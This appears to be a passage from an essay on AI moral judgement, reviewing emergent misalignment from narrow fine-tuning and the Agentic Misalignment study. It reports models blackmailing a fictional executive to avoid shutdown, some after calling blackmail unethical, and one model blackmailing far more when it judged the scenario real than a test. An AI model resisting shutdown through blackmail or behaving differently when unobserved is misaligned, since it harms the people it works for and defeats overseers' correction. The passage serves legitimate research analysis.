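*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. It reports that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also moved the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated questions. Apparently the narrow training uses structure the model already has. The unevenness may fit the idea of speakers slightly better, since few villains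 are bad in every respect, but a general scale that applied more strongly to some questions than to others would produce the same pattern.

A better test would use a speaker who is malicious but careful. Suppose researchers trained a model on threatening letters from a debt collector whose arithmetic is always correct. If the model has learned a single scale from good to bad, it should become threatening and also start making arithmetic mistakes. If it has learned a type of speaker, it should become threatening but still get the arithmetic right.

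Whichever interpretation is right, the experiment gives the convergence argument little support, because the model could have learned either the scale or the cast of characters from human writing. The experiment suggests that evaluative concepts can be well organised inside a system that learned from people. It also shows that training can easily use that organisation to produce bad behaviour, though the change can be just as easy to undo. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

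### Judging and acting

All the studies of moral judgement above asked models for ratings or choices in imaginary cases. A system can represent what people value without caring about it, so researchers also need to observe what models do when they can act.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email account. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Those models are now old, and the researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being shut down.

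Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it. They had applied the concept correctly to a new case without being asked. When Lynch and colleagues added instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%.

The experiment measured the models' conduct systematically, but its only evidence of their judgement is what they happened to write. A stricter study would ask the same models, in separate sessions, whether blackmail would be wrong in exactly this situation, and compare their answers with what they did. If a model condemned the blackmail but committed it anyway, ignorance of human values could not explain its conduct, and better training data about what people find wrong would do little to correct it. The model might instead be playing a cornered schemer because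 the story calls for one, as the "speaker" interpretation of emergent misalignment would lead us to expect.

Lynch and colleagues found a sign that the apparent stakes matter when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A questionnaire about moral dilemmas is obviously a test, so a model's answers may be a particularly poor guide to what it would do with access to someone's email.
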